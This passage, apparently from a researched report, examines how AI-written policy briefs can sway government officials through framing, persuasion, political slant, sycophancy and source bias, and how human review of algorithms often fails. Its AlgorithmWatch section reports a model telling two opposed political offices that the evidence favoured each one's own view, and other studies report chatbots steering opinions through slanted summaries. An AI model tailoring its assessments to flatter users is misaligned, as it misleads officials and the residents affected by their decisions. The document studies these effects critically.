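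*Reactive Writers* (2026) examines how people respond to an opinionated assistant while they write. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw, so they could evaluate only what it offered. The paper describes its work as not strictly causal, and its strongest implications concern assistants that take a side. Still, it explains how someone can honestly approve every sentence and end up with an argument she would not have written. An assistant that offers five sound reasons for a taller barrier and none for moving homes puts the official in this position, much as the narrow list of options did.

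Other experiments have tested slanted answers and summaries. Jillian Fisher and colleagues, in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to act as mayor and divide a city's money among services such as education and public safety. After talking to a chatbot with a partisan slant, participants shifted their budgets towards that slant, even when it favoured the other party. Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues (2026) had people read about historical protests in the United States, either in Wikipedia entries or in summaries by GPT-4o. Those who read the summaries gave more liberal opinions about the events, even when the researchers had not asked the model for a slant. The budget experiment is closer to government work because participants had to weigh public aims against each other, but they were members of the public making hypothetical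 decisions.

### Open persuasion

AI systems can also change minds by arguing openly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems changed more minds than champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

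These effects may be larger than those of a slanted writing assistant, but an official has defences against open persuasion that don't work against framing. She knows someone is making a case, so she can ask for the opposing one. She can also check the claims, and if they are false, the damage is mainly to p and a correction may undo it. If a true argument leads her to care more about displaced residents, she can cite it in her reasons, and others can answer it.

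An official who reads "Two hundred people will be saved" can't detect the influence of the wording by checking the facts, because both this wording and the alternative are true. She may not know that the wording influenced her, and would then leave it out of even an honest account of her decision.

The same paragraph can count as open persuasion or as unnoticed framing, depending on what the reader asked for. An official who asked for the best case for a flood barrier will expect the text to stress flooded streets, but she has no reason to discount the same text if she asked for a neutral summary. Even when the persuasion is open, an official can't check hundreds of plausible claims before a deadline.

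### Whether the choice of words carries information

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* that equivalent descriptions can tell the reader different things, contrary to what the case against framing assumes. In one experiment, people had a full cup of water and an empty one, and poured half the water from the first into the second. When then asked for the "half-empty" cup, they tended to pick the one that had started full. Both cups held the same amount, but the phrase also conveyed something about how full the cup had been before.

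Speakers choose words for reasons, and listeners can sensibly draw conclusions from those choices. Suppose half of all flood schemes perform better than the usual standard. Suppose also that engineers write "protects 95% of homes", instead of "leaves 5% exposed", for 80% of the better schemes and 30% of the worse ones. After reading "protects", the official should believe that the chance of a better scheme is

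(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 73%

After reading "leaves exposed", she should put p at about 22%. She sees the same percentage of homes each time, but she could reasonably decide differently because the wording gives her good evidence for changing p. Her different decision would look like a framing effect.

This is a serious objection to calling every framing effect irrational, especially for attribute framing. Whether it excuses the effect of an AI-written brief depends on why the system used the words it did. If the system writes "protects" for 90% of schemes of either sort because its developers trained it to sound positive, the word carries no information and the chance stays at 50%. An official who reads the brief as if an engineer had written it will be overconfident in the scheme. Models learn from human writing, so they may reproduce some of the engineers' habits, but the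 official can't tell from one brief how closely its wording follows them.

A related criticism of the disease problem is that "200 people will be saved" might mean that *at least* 200 will be, which would make the certain programme better under that wording. David Mandel (2014) found that the framing effect disappeared when he added the word "exactly", but Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin (2016) reported that it persisted when they tried to remove the ambiguity. Ambiguity may therefore explain part of the effect but probably not all of it. The cause matters little to the people affected by a government decision, because an official misled by an ambiguous brief has still made a decision that she would not have made after reading a clear one.

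### Whether there is a prior value to protect

A deeper objection comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often don't have a ready-made preference to report. They work one out when asked, and the method of asking affects the result. If so, a brief can't have distorted the official's weights, because she had no settled weights before she read it.

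An experiment by Slovic, Tversky and Shmuel Sattath (1988) shows how much the presentation of options can affect a policy choice. They told participants that about 600 people died in traffic accidents in Israel each year and described two safety programmes. One would reduce deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. About two-thirds of those asked to choose preferred the first. The researchers gave other participants the same figures without the first programme's cost, and asked what cost would make the two equally attractive. Only about 4% gave a figure above $55 million.

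The first programme saves 70 more lives and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 for each extra life saved. Most people who chose between the programmes valued a life at more than that, while nearly everyone who filled in the blank valued it at less. Because neither question is biased or misleading, it is hard to say which answer reveals the true weight people give to lives against money, and Slovic argues that there may be no true weight.

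The objection is strongest for unfamiliar trade-offs between unlike things, such as lives and money, and governments face many of these. It is weaker where people already hold general principles. In Sniderman and Theriault's experiment, people who heard both sides gave answers closer to their own principles, which suggests that they had some to begin with.

A decision also does not need an exact weight. In the flood example, the official switches to the taller barrier only if she gives flood loss more than twice the weight of spending. Suppose different fair descriptions would lead her to weights anywhere between 1 and 1.8. She has no single true weight, but she prefers the 70-centimetre barrier at every weight in that range. If the range were 1 to 3, her choice would depend on which description she read.

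A judgement that holds under several fair wordings has better standing than one that depends on a single wording, because a decision should not depend on something that nobody, including the official, would give as a reason for it. Whether the brief counted survivors or deaths, for example, is not a reason to gamble with 600 lives. This argument holds even if the official has no hidden preference that the right question would uncover.

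Someone still has to decide which wordings are fair, and that decision can't be purely technical. A reasonable test is whether supporters of each option would agree that its description is accurate and hides nothing important. An official can still judge wrongly when the wordings pass this test. She might neglect poor boroughs however the options were worded, in which case the mistake would lie in her values.

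If an official reads the options in more than one wording and her judgement changes, she learns that she hasn't yet decided how much flood protection is worth. She can then work it out and give reasons that residents can challenge. If she reads only one version, she won't know that the question was open, and the wording will have settled it for her. Slovic's argument makes control over the wording more important, because the less settled an official's values are, the more of the value judgement passes to the person or AI system that writes the brief.

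## What AI models favour, and how an official's question changes the answer

In most experiments with slanted assistants, researchers chose which side the system would favour. A language model that an agency buys may already have a slant, even if nobody intended one. Its answers can also change depending on what an official reveals about her views, her minister or her sources. The flood official could therefore receive a brief with the same slant everyone else gets, or one slanted towards what she already thinks.

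### Where a model's leanings come from

A language model first learns from huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet. Schaul (2026) points out in the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that companies can choose which text to include. Ceren Budak, a professor at the University of Michigan, told him that the data tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic people. Such a leaning may not show up as a difference between left and right.

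Developers then pay people to score the model's answers, and train it to produce more answers like those that score well. The raters' preferences influence the model even if nobody writes them down. For example, if raters tend to like answers that agree with them, the model will learn to agree.

Written rules are a third influence. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, several stages of Claude's training use a document describing how the model should behave, and Claude itself uses the document to write training examples. Anthropic has also rewarded answers that fit written character traits, including a commitment to discuss politics as objectively and fairly as possible. Mind Matters (2024) describes experiments in which the researcher David Rozado needed only modest computing power and little training data to shift models to chosen political positions.

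The last influence is the agency, which can give the model a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before any question. A department could tell its assistant to write for a minister who has promised a barrier, and the official using the tool might never see that instruction.

It is hard to tell from outside which of the four produced a particular answer. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* notes that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave many left-leaning answers in the Post's test but took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matches Musk's own. The article infers that somebody intervened on that topic, which is plausible, but the answer alone can't prove it.

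### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic's published constitution for Claude calls for "professional reticence" about contested political topics such as abortion. By default, Claude may discuss the arguments but should not offer a personal opinion. It should also never manipulate users against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should help users make their own decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". The rules also come close to banning emphasis framing because, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, they prohibit steering by selective emphasis.

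Frazier and Reddie (2026) observe in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* that Anthropic's document describes the character it wants Claude to have, while OpenAI's gives more explicit directions. But both companies treat neutrality largely as a default that others can change. In the version of the Model Spec that thezvi summarises in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, taking an objective point of view is a "user-level" rule, so a user can ask for a one-sided case. Maginative reports that developers who build on OpenAI's models may specialise them, but may not have them claim to be neutral while secretly pushing an agenda.

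Anthropic lets *operators*, the organisations that deploy Claude, restrict what it discusses, as long as they don't turn it against its users' basic interests. Claude should still be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why. If a department instructs its assistant not to discuss moving homes, an official who asks about it should at least learn that the subject is off limits, but an official who never thinks to ask won't find out about the restriction. These protections are also mainly for users, whereas a slanted flood brief harms residents most. The constitution makes an exception where following an operator would cause significant harm to third parties, but it's unclear whether omitting a policy option would count.

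Some safeguards also apply only in a developer's own app. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic rewrote Claude's system prompt with instructions to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and be able to describe opposing views as their supporters would. An agency that builds its own tool on the model writes its own system prompt, so it can't assume that the tool will have those instructions.

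### Testing for political slant

Written rules describe what a developer wants, so someone has to test whether the model follows them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's test suite for the whole Model Spec. Anthropic has a test specifically for politics. According to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*, the company wrote pairs of prompts, one favouring a left-leaning perspective and the other a right-leaning one, and an automated grader scored how even-handed the answers were.

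The Post instead asked each model more than two dozen political questions from a study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, and told it to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Post also asked every question five times, and the proportions stayed fairly stable.

| Developer | Anthropic's test, 2025: even-handedness | The Post's test, 2026: answers with only left-leaning arguments |
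|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 7% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 40% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 94% | Claude Opus 4.8: 43% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 80% |

Meta's Llama 4 had the lowest score in Anthropic's test, at 66%. In the Post's test, 70% of answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro had only left-leaning arguments. So did half of the answers from Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers and Claude in 57%. Just one answer from GPT-5.5 had only right-leaning arguments.

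The two tests use different model versions and measure different things. Anthropic's prompts already lean one way, so its score reflects whether the model treats both sides equally well. Its latest scores in 2026 were 95% and 96%, according to TokenFeed's *Claude will help you vote impartially, it promises*. The Post's questions show what a model says when nobody has indicated a preference. A model could score well on Anthropic's test and still favour one side on the Post's, just as a speechwriter can write equally good speeches for two parties and still support one. A model that simply agreed with everybody could also score well on Anthropic's test, because it would treat both sides equally.

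Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the Post's results, and Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use Claude, usually with more room for context. Anthropic's objection is fair, because a model may leave out one side of an argument to stay under 30 words. But the word limit can't fully explain the results, since Gemini nearly always included both sides. An official who asks for a one-paragraph summary imposes a similar limit.

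Other tests only partly agree. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini aligned with the left, while Grok's mostly tilted right. The study found that 90% of answers about elections failed, but this figure includes factual errors and poor sources as well as bias, so it does not measure slant. In Denmark, researchers asked several models to take positions on statements from questionnaires for election candidates. According to University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), they concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice.

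Whoever labels the answers also affects the results. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two AI judges scored the stance of each answer. They differed by three points or more on 806 answers, nearly two-thirds of them about gun control. A single left or right label also doesn't show how an answer leans. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes four ways an answer can lean: treating one position as the only defensible one, using loaded language, leaving out one side's facts, and making moral judgements that go beyond the evidence.

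### Four meanings of "neutral"

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan tools and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into their output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. Agencies must write these requirements into their contracts.

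The word "intentionally" allows a slant that comes from internet text or raters, and the exception for judgements that the user prompts allows a model to agree with whoever is asking. Frazier and Reddie add that it is unclear how skewed a model's answers must be before an agency should reject the model.

A deeper difficulty is that people mean different things by "neutral". Suppose the flood official asks whether the city should move homes away from the river, most residents are against it and most flood experts are in favour. A neutral answer could be:

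- equal space for the arguments on each side;
- the position closest to the middle of public opinion, which is against moving homes;
- the experts' consensus, which is in favour;
- a refusal to comment on the choice.

No single answer can meet all four standards, and each standard has problems. Giving each side equal space can make a weak or repugnant case look respectable. In the Post's test, for example, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory.

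Public opinion often has no useful middle position. Frazier and Reddie argue that on issues such as abortion and firearms, averaging the public's views produces a position that almost no citizen holds. Public opinion can also conflict with other standards, such as basic rights. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Their answers look slanted compared with the polls, but an opponent of the death penalty would say that a majority can't settle a question of basic rights.

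Expert consensus is the natural standard for facts, and The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with it. But flood experts have no special authority over how much a family's attachment to its home should count against safety. Refusing to answer avoids that problem but is little help. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which reports political quizzes given to seven chatbots, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. A model that has to summarise evidence for a brief can't refuse in the same way, because it must choose what to include.

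For most contested value questions, the most useful standard is probably a fair account of each side's best reasons, because it lets the official weigh them. The public seems to like this approach too. In the Dartmouth and Stanford survey of 10,000 Americans, people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party. Someone still has to decide which questions are contested and which sides deserve to be included.

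In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested another solution, which was to let users personalise the model, because "neutral" means different things to different people. That may suit private users, but an official who personalises her assistant could end up with briefs that favour her own politics.

### When the answer follows the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to fit its answer to the views the user appears to hold. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes small tests in which the campaign group AlgorithmWatch imitated requests from officials to look for this and related effects.

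In one test, the prompt was written as if by a policy analyst preparing for a hearing in the German parliament. The offices of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, had each asked for help with testimony on AI regulation. Both offices said they wanted to be evidence-based and to acknowledge uncertainty. The model's reply to each had to include an "evidence-based assessment" of whether the evidence favoured strong regulation or counted against it, with a level of confidence.

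The model told Esken's office that the evidence better supported strong regulation, but told Merz's office that the evidence better supported caution. It gave both answers "with Medium confidence".

AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the opinions stated in the requests also differed. Esken's office said it supported strong regulation, while Merz's said it was worried about sweeping rules. The prompt also told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The test therefore can't show whether the party, the stated opinion or the instruction to be helpful made the difference. AlgorithmWatch also says that its tests were small and that in some cases a similar change had no such effect, or the chatbot pointed out that it was being asked to support a particular assumption.

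Even one such reversal matters for the reservation rule, because the estimate seems to have changed with the values. An official who gets such an answer may think she has compared her values with independent evidence, when her values helped to produce that evidence. This can happen even if she states no opinion, because context can also signal values, and some guidance for officials recommends adding context such as "this is for Minister X".

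Newer models may be less easily led. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested a related weakness by putting a view in the prompt and varying who was said to hold it. When a note presented the view as the model's own earlier judgement, GPT-4o committed to it in 80.6% of trials, compared with 10.8% under neutral wording. Such effects were much smaller in five newer models.

### How the named source changes an assessment

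In AlgorithmWatch's other main example, a model rated the same argument differently depending on its stated source. AlgorithmWatch asked the model to rate, from 0 to 1, the strength of a short argument that Switzerland should reconsider nuclear power. The argument scored 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, part of the university ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which has long opposed nuclear power. The model's stated reason was that a pro-nuclear stance from the foundation was "highly implausible".

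Many people would draw the opposite conclusion, because an argument that persuades a long-standing opponent may be a particularly good one. There was some reason to doubt that the foundation had really said this, but the rating combined that doubt with the separate question of whether the argument is strong.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (first published in January 2026 and revised that October), by Michele Loi, one of the researchers, reports 26 test runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Both nuclear scores came from one conversation in which Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same text seven times. The argument scored 0.72 without a source, 0.14 less with the foundation's name and 0.06 more with the institute's. But the model's earlier answers were still in the conversation each time, so they may have affected its ratings as well as the new name. In eight of the 26 runs, all seven ratings were identical.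 Loi has withdrawn the effect sizes he first published, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.58 is best treated as an example.

A later study by Loi provides stronger evidence. He registered its design in advance and collected 2,976 ratings from six systems, requesting each one separately so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. On GPT-6 Sol, a national-security argument about AI policy averaged 0.36 when attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.64 when attributed to the College Republicans. A civil-rights argument averaged 0.74 and 0.72 respectively. The College Republicans' name raised the rating of only the first argument, so a general preference for the group doesn't explain the gap. The pattern fits the idea that the model marks arguments down when they come from an unexpected source, though the study didn't isolate that cause. GPT-4o showed only small effects of this kind.

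Loi argues against solving this problem by having the model ignore sources. An official can check a calculation without knowing who did it, but when a water company says its reservoirs can't hold any more, she needs to know that the company would have to pay for new ones. Loi wants explicit rules about when a source should count. Claude Sonnet 4 ended one test conversation by stating that the strength of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and ended another by stressing the importance of considering the source. Either principle can be sensible, but an official can't tell which one shaped the summary she is reading.

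### What ministers ask chatbots

How much these effects matter depends on what officials type, and little of that is public. The best account comes from Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. AlgorithmWatch cites an interview with the newspaper *Die Zeit* in which he said he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot unstructured ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three more, thinks about the result and tries again, usually four or five times.

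Sycophancy could easily go unnoticed here, since the minister starts with his own view. There is no public evidence that it has changed any of his decisions, and going through several rounds may help him find weaknesses in his ideas. But outsiders can't check. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

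Merz, now chancellor, has said he tried an AI tool on a pension law and found its suggestions astonishing, down to specific wording. In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained seven ChatGPT prompts from Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. In one, Kyle asked why small and medium-sized businesses were so slow to adopt AI. This wording presupposes that adoption is slow, and a model that answers on those terms will list causes without addressing whether faster adoption would be good for those businesses. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

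### Why the two faults need different remedies

Some invented figures show how differently a fixed slant and sycophancy affect a group of officials. Suppose one official thinks there is a 60% chance that strong AI regulation would limit the power of large companies, and another thinks the chance is 40%. Both treat the AI system as an adviser that is right 80% of the time. If it tells the first official that regulation would work, her estimate should rise to

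(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 86%

The same calculation gives the other figures.

| | Before asking | A system that always supports regulation | A system that always agrees with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official | 60% | 86% | 86% |
| Second official | 40% | 73% | 14% |

The officials learn nothing about regulation from either system, because each system would have given the same answer whatever the evidence was. The system with a fixed slant moves both officials towards regulation and brings their views closer together. The sycophantic system moves them more than 70 points apart, and each believes that the evidence supports her view.

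To discover a fixed slant, officials need to compare the model's answers with an outside source, such as another model, independent experts or the citizen panels that Frazier and Reddie propose. Comparing their answers with one another won't reveal it, because everyone's answers lean the same way. Once an agency knows the direction of the slant, it can change the model or its instructions for everybody at once.

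A test like the Post's, which gives the model no information about the user, can miss sycophancy. Averaging over many users can also hide it, because answers that flatter the left cancel out answers that flatter the right. To find it, testers have to ask the same question while stating opposite views, as AlgorithmWatch did. Two officials who disagree could also discover it by comparing their briefs, but in a department whose staff all share the minister's view, the briefs would agree. Tests for agreement with the user may also miss excessive trust in a named source. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) treats these as separate faults and tests them by attributing the same wrong answer either to an expert source or to the user.

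A remedy for a model's slant can make its flattery worse, and vice versa. Personalisation might satisfy users who complain of a slant, but it gives the model more of their views to repeat. An official who hides her opinion to avoid flattery gets the model's default answer, and in the Post's test GPT-5.5's default answer was one-sided and left-leaning four times out of five. If she asks for the best case on each side, she is less exposed to both faults, although the model still chooses which arguments count as the best.

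## What human review catches and what it misses

Most rules on government AI depend on an official who reads the system's output and can reject it. This safeguard works only if she notices when the output is slanted or flatters her. Philosophers have tried to define the kind of control she needs, and researchers have studied how judges and social workers exercise it.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined it when he called on the British government to regulate such weapons (Wood 2026, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*). Critics of these weapons saw that putting a person somewhere in the process was not enough, because a soldier can press the button that releases a weapon without understanding the situation or the machine. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons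 now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but the older phrase has spread to medicine, driverless cars and AI in general.

Moyes did not explain in any detail what such control involves. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven supplied a fuller theory in 2018, with two conditions that Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, sets out:

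- **Tracking**: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing**: at least one person understands what the system can do and appreciates her own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

The "system" here includes the people, rules and institutions around the software. A flood brief that gives only the city's total loss fails the tracking condition, because it matters whether the losses fall on poor boroughs. An agency can't satisfy the tracing condition just by naming someone responsible. Kozlovski gives the example of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Declaring the safety driver responsible would not have been enough, because the driver also needed the right training and a realistic chance to act on it.

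Wood thinks tracking can be too strict a requirement. He imagines a smart thermostat that learns how warm he feels and adjusts his office to suit him. When he wears a thick sweater, it cools the room, although a visiting colleague has a medical condition and may fall ill in the cold. The thermostat has failed to respond to a moral reason, but Wood says it is still under his control and the failure is his, perhaps because he forgot about the colleague. In his view, people can control a system by setting limits on it in advance, even if nobody supervises it while it runs. That argument is convincing for a thermostat, because its owner already knows what he wants, but less so for a flood brief, because the official partly relies on the system to identify what she ought to consider.

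The system can also make both conditions easier to meet, for the wrong reason, by influencing what the official cares about. Suppose a vivid paragraph about flooded streets triples the weight she gives to flood loss, and the brief then recommends the taller barrier. The recommendation seems to pass the tracking test because it fits her reasons, but it fits them partly because the brief changed them. Tracing also seems satisfied, because she understands the software and accepts responsibility for the decision.

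Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory has an answer to this. They adapted their conditions from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 account of moral responsibility, which requires that the process leading to a decision be the person's own. Manipulation or brainwashing can therefore reduce a person's responsibility. But a framing effect that nobody intended is not obviously manipulation, and every official gets some of her reasons from other people. She can disown a change in the weight she gives a consideration only if she knows about it, and the participants in Green and Chen's experiment did not seem to notice such a change.

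### Choices that reasons do not settle

Kozlovski raises a different problem, which remains even if nothing has influenced the official's values. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and for many people it wouldn't.

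Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*. The reasons show that several options are acceptable, but they don't make one the best or all of them equally good. He thinks such cases are common, and gives the example of an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages or poor conditions. The officer could negotiate with them or punish them, and has to balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Someone could assign a number to each consideration and calculate an answer, but the numbers would impose a ranking that the reasons don't support.

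The flood decision has the same structure if the official could reasonably hold a range of weights, some favouring the 70-centimetre barrier and others the taller one. The official could pick a precise weight, even though the choice is partly arbitrary. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggests that a person can instead commit herself to one of the options and so give herself a new reason to choose it. If Chang is right, who chooses matters most in these cases, because the choice helps determine what the person, or here the government, stands for.

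Suppose an AI system recommends the taller barrier. The official checks its reasons and finds them sound, as she would have if it had recommended the other option. Her review could catch a bad reason, such as favouring a borough for how it votes. But here she has no error to find, so she is likely to approve the recommendation, and the system's output then settles a question she was supposed to decide. Kozlovski warns that people in this position may be reluctant to contest a recommendation and may lose some ownership of their decisions.

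He separates three senses of responsibility that official rules tend to treat as one: who deserves blame for a decision, who can explain it, and whose values it expresses. Checking a system's recommendation for bad reasons may be enough for a reviewer to deserve blame for the decision, but it isn't enough for her to explain it. If a system recommends patient A over patient B for an organ transplant and cites A's age, the doctor still can't explain the choice, because other factors favoured B. She would need to know how the system weighed age against those factors. Even a full explanation would not make that weighting an expression of her own values.

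Some theorists think systems should make no recommendation in such cases. Kozlovski objects that this could make the systems much less useful if the cases are as common as he believes. The rest of the brief would also remain, including its wording and the order of the options, which have more influence when the reasons are finely balanced.

### What policies ask of reviewers

Laws and guidelines give much less detail than the philosophers do about what a reviewer must be able to do. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and sorted them by their main requirement.

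| Requirement | Documents | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | Token human involvement is enough to avoid the rule |
| Preserve human discretion | 14 | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | People are bad at judging when to override an algorithm |
| Make human involvement "meaningful" | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines the term, and the usual ingredients don't work well |

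Laws that limit solely automated decisions don't cover most of the controversial systems, because a person already makes the final decision in high-stakes areas such as criminal justice and child welfare. Many of these laws also let people ask for a human review after an automated decision. Green points out that the harm may already have happened by then, and that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review.

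Green argues against relying on human discretion, citing a study of live facial recognition in London in which police judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges, by contrast, often depart from algorithmic advice, but Green says they typically do so in harmful ways, for example by detaining people whom the tool recommended releasing.

The documents that ask for meaningful human involvement suggest that reviewers should have the power to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green finds that judges already have the power to disagree and often use it badly. Explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong, and in one study, showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its mistakes. Training doesn't eliminate over-reliance on the algorithm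 either.

Human review is difficult partly because of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to notice when it is wrong, even though judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

Green concludes that these policies provide "a false sense of security". In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk tool called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the defendant's protection depends on a kind of discretion with a poor record.

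Oversight can also move the blame to the wrong person. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, though he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use the system were more responsible than the detective, and he would require agencies to justify such systems publicly before adopting them.

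His survey argues strongly against assuming that a human reviewer will correct an algorithm. Its evidence about value judgements is less clear, because calling an override "detrimental" requires a standard to judge it by. A judge who detains someone the tool would release may have misjudged the risk, or she may accept the tool's estimate but care more about public safety than its designers did. The second kind of override might be bad policy, but it uses the discretion that the reservation rule is meant to preserve.

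### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the best-known reason why reviewers miss mistakes. It leads people to follow a system's wrong advice despite evidence against it (an *error of commission*) or fail to act because the system didn't alert them (an *error of omission*). Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) produced both errors in a simulated flight task. People with a computer aid that was usually right missed events it didn't flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments showed something else. People without the aid monitored the instruments better.

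The flood official would make an error of commission if she approved a barrier even though a survey in her own files showed that the riverbed couldn't support it. She would make an error of omission if she never looked at the consultation responses because the brief didn't mention the rescue crews' objection.

People can also rely on a system too little. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, review research on *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. They observe that studies of automation bias mostly involve diagnosis, such as finding a fault in a machine, where there is a fact to discover, while studies of aversion mostly involve forecasts of human behaviour, where everyone is sometimes wrong. Complex tasks and time pressure tend to increase over-reliance, while having to answer to other people reduces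 it. A policy brief mixes diagnosis with forecasting, so neither line of research predicts whether an official will rely on the system too much or too little.

### Judges who override or ignore scores

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a risk score that Virginia judges see when they sentence offenders. Youth raises predicted risk, so the tool would have led to longer sentences for young people if judges had followed it. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss 2023) reports that judges systematically departed from the tool's recommendations, which reduced that effect. Stevenson and Doleac connect this to a long-standing practice of treating young offenders as less blameworthy. This suggests that judges kept weighing blame, a value the score left out. But the judges also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, so their discretion also allowed unequal treatment.

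Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky is harder to read as a defence of judges' values. The state introduced a pretrial score as part of a bail reform, but this did not increase releases overall, and the racial gap widened. De-Arteaga and colleagues report two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely, and judges overrode its low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Giving more weight to public safety can't by itself explain the second pattern, because it would make a judge stricter with all defendants of equal risk. Some judges may have had other information about the defendants, or may have judged the risk differently by race.

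Pennsylvania judges mostly ignored a sentencing tool introduced in July 2020. Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15, from five counties. Only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. The state sentencing commission's figures also showed no change in the practice the tool was meant to influence.

The reasons lay mainly in the tool's design and the judges' habits, and had little to do with fear of computers. After years of public criticism, the commission had removed the risk score from what judges saw. The final version printed "NA" for most people and "Additional Information" for those at low or high risk, to suggest that the judge order a background report. Judges already had settled habits about ordering these reports, and nearly half didn't find them useful. Some had never noticed the tool on their forms, and one phoned a supervising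 judge during the interview to check that it existed.

About half of the judges also raised an objection about values, that such tools ignore a defendant's humanity, but Pruss found that this was usually a secondary reason. A judge who has never noticed a recommendation has not rejected it on principle, so the study mainly shows that a tool can fail to influence anyone. The sample was small, though it probably included more judges interested in risk tools than a random sample would have.

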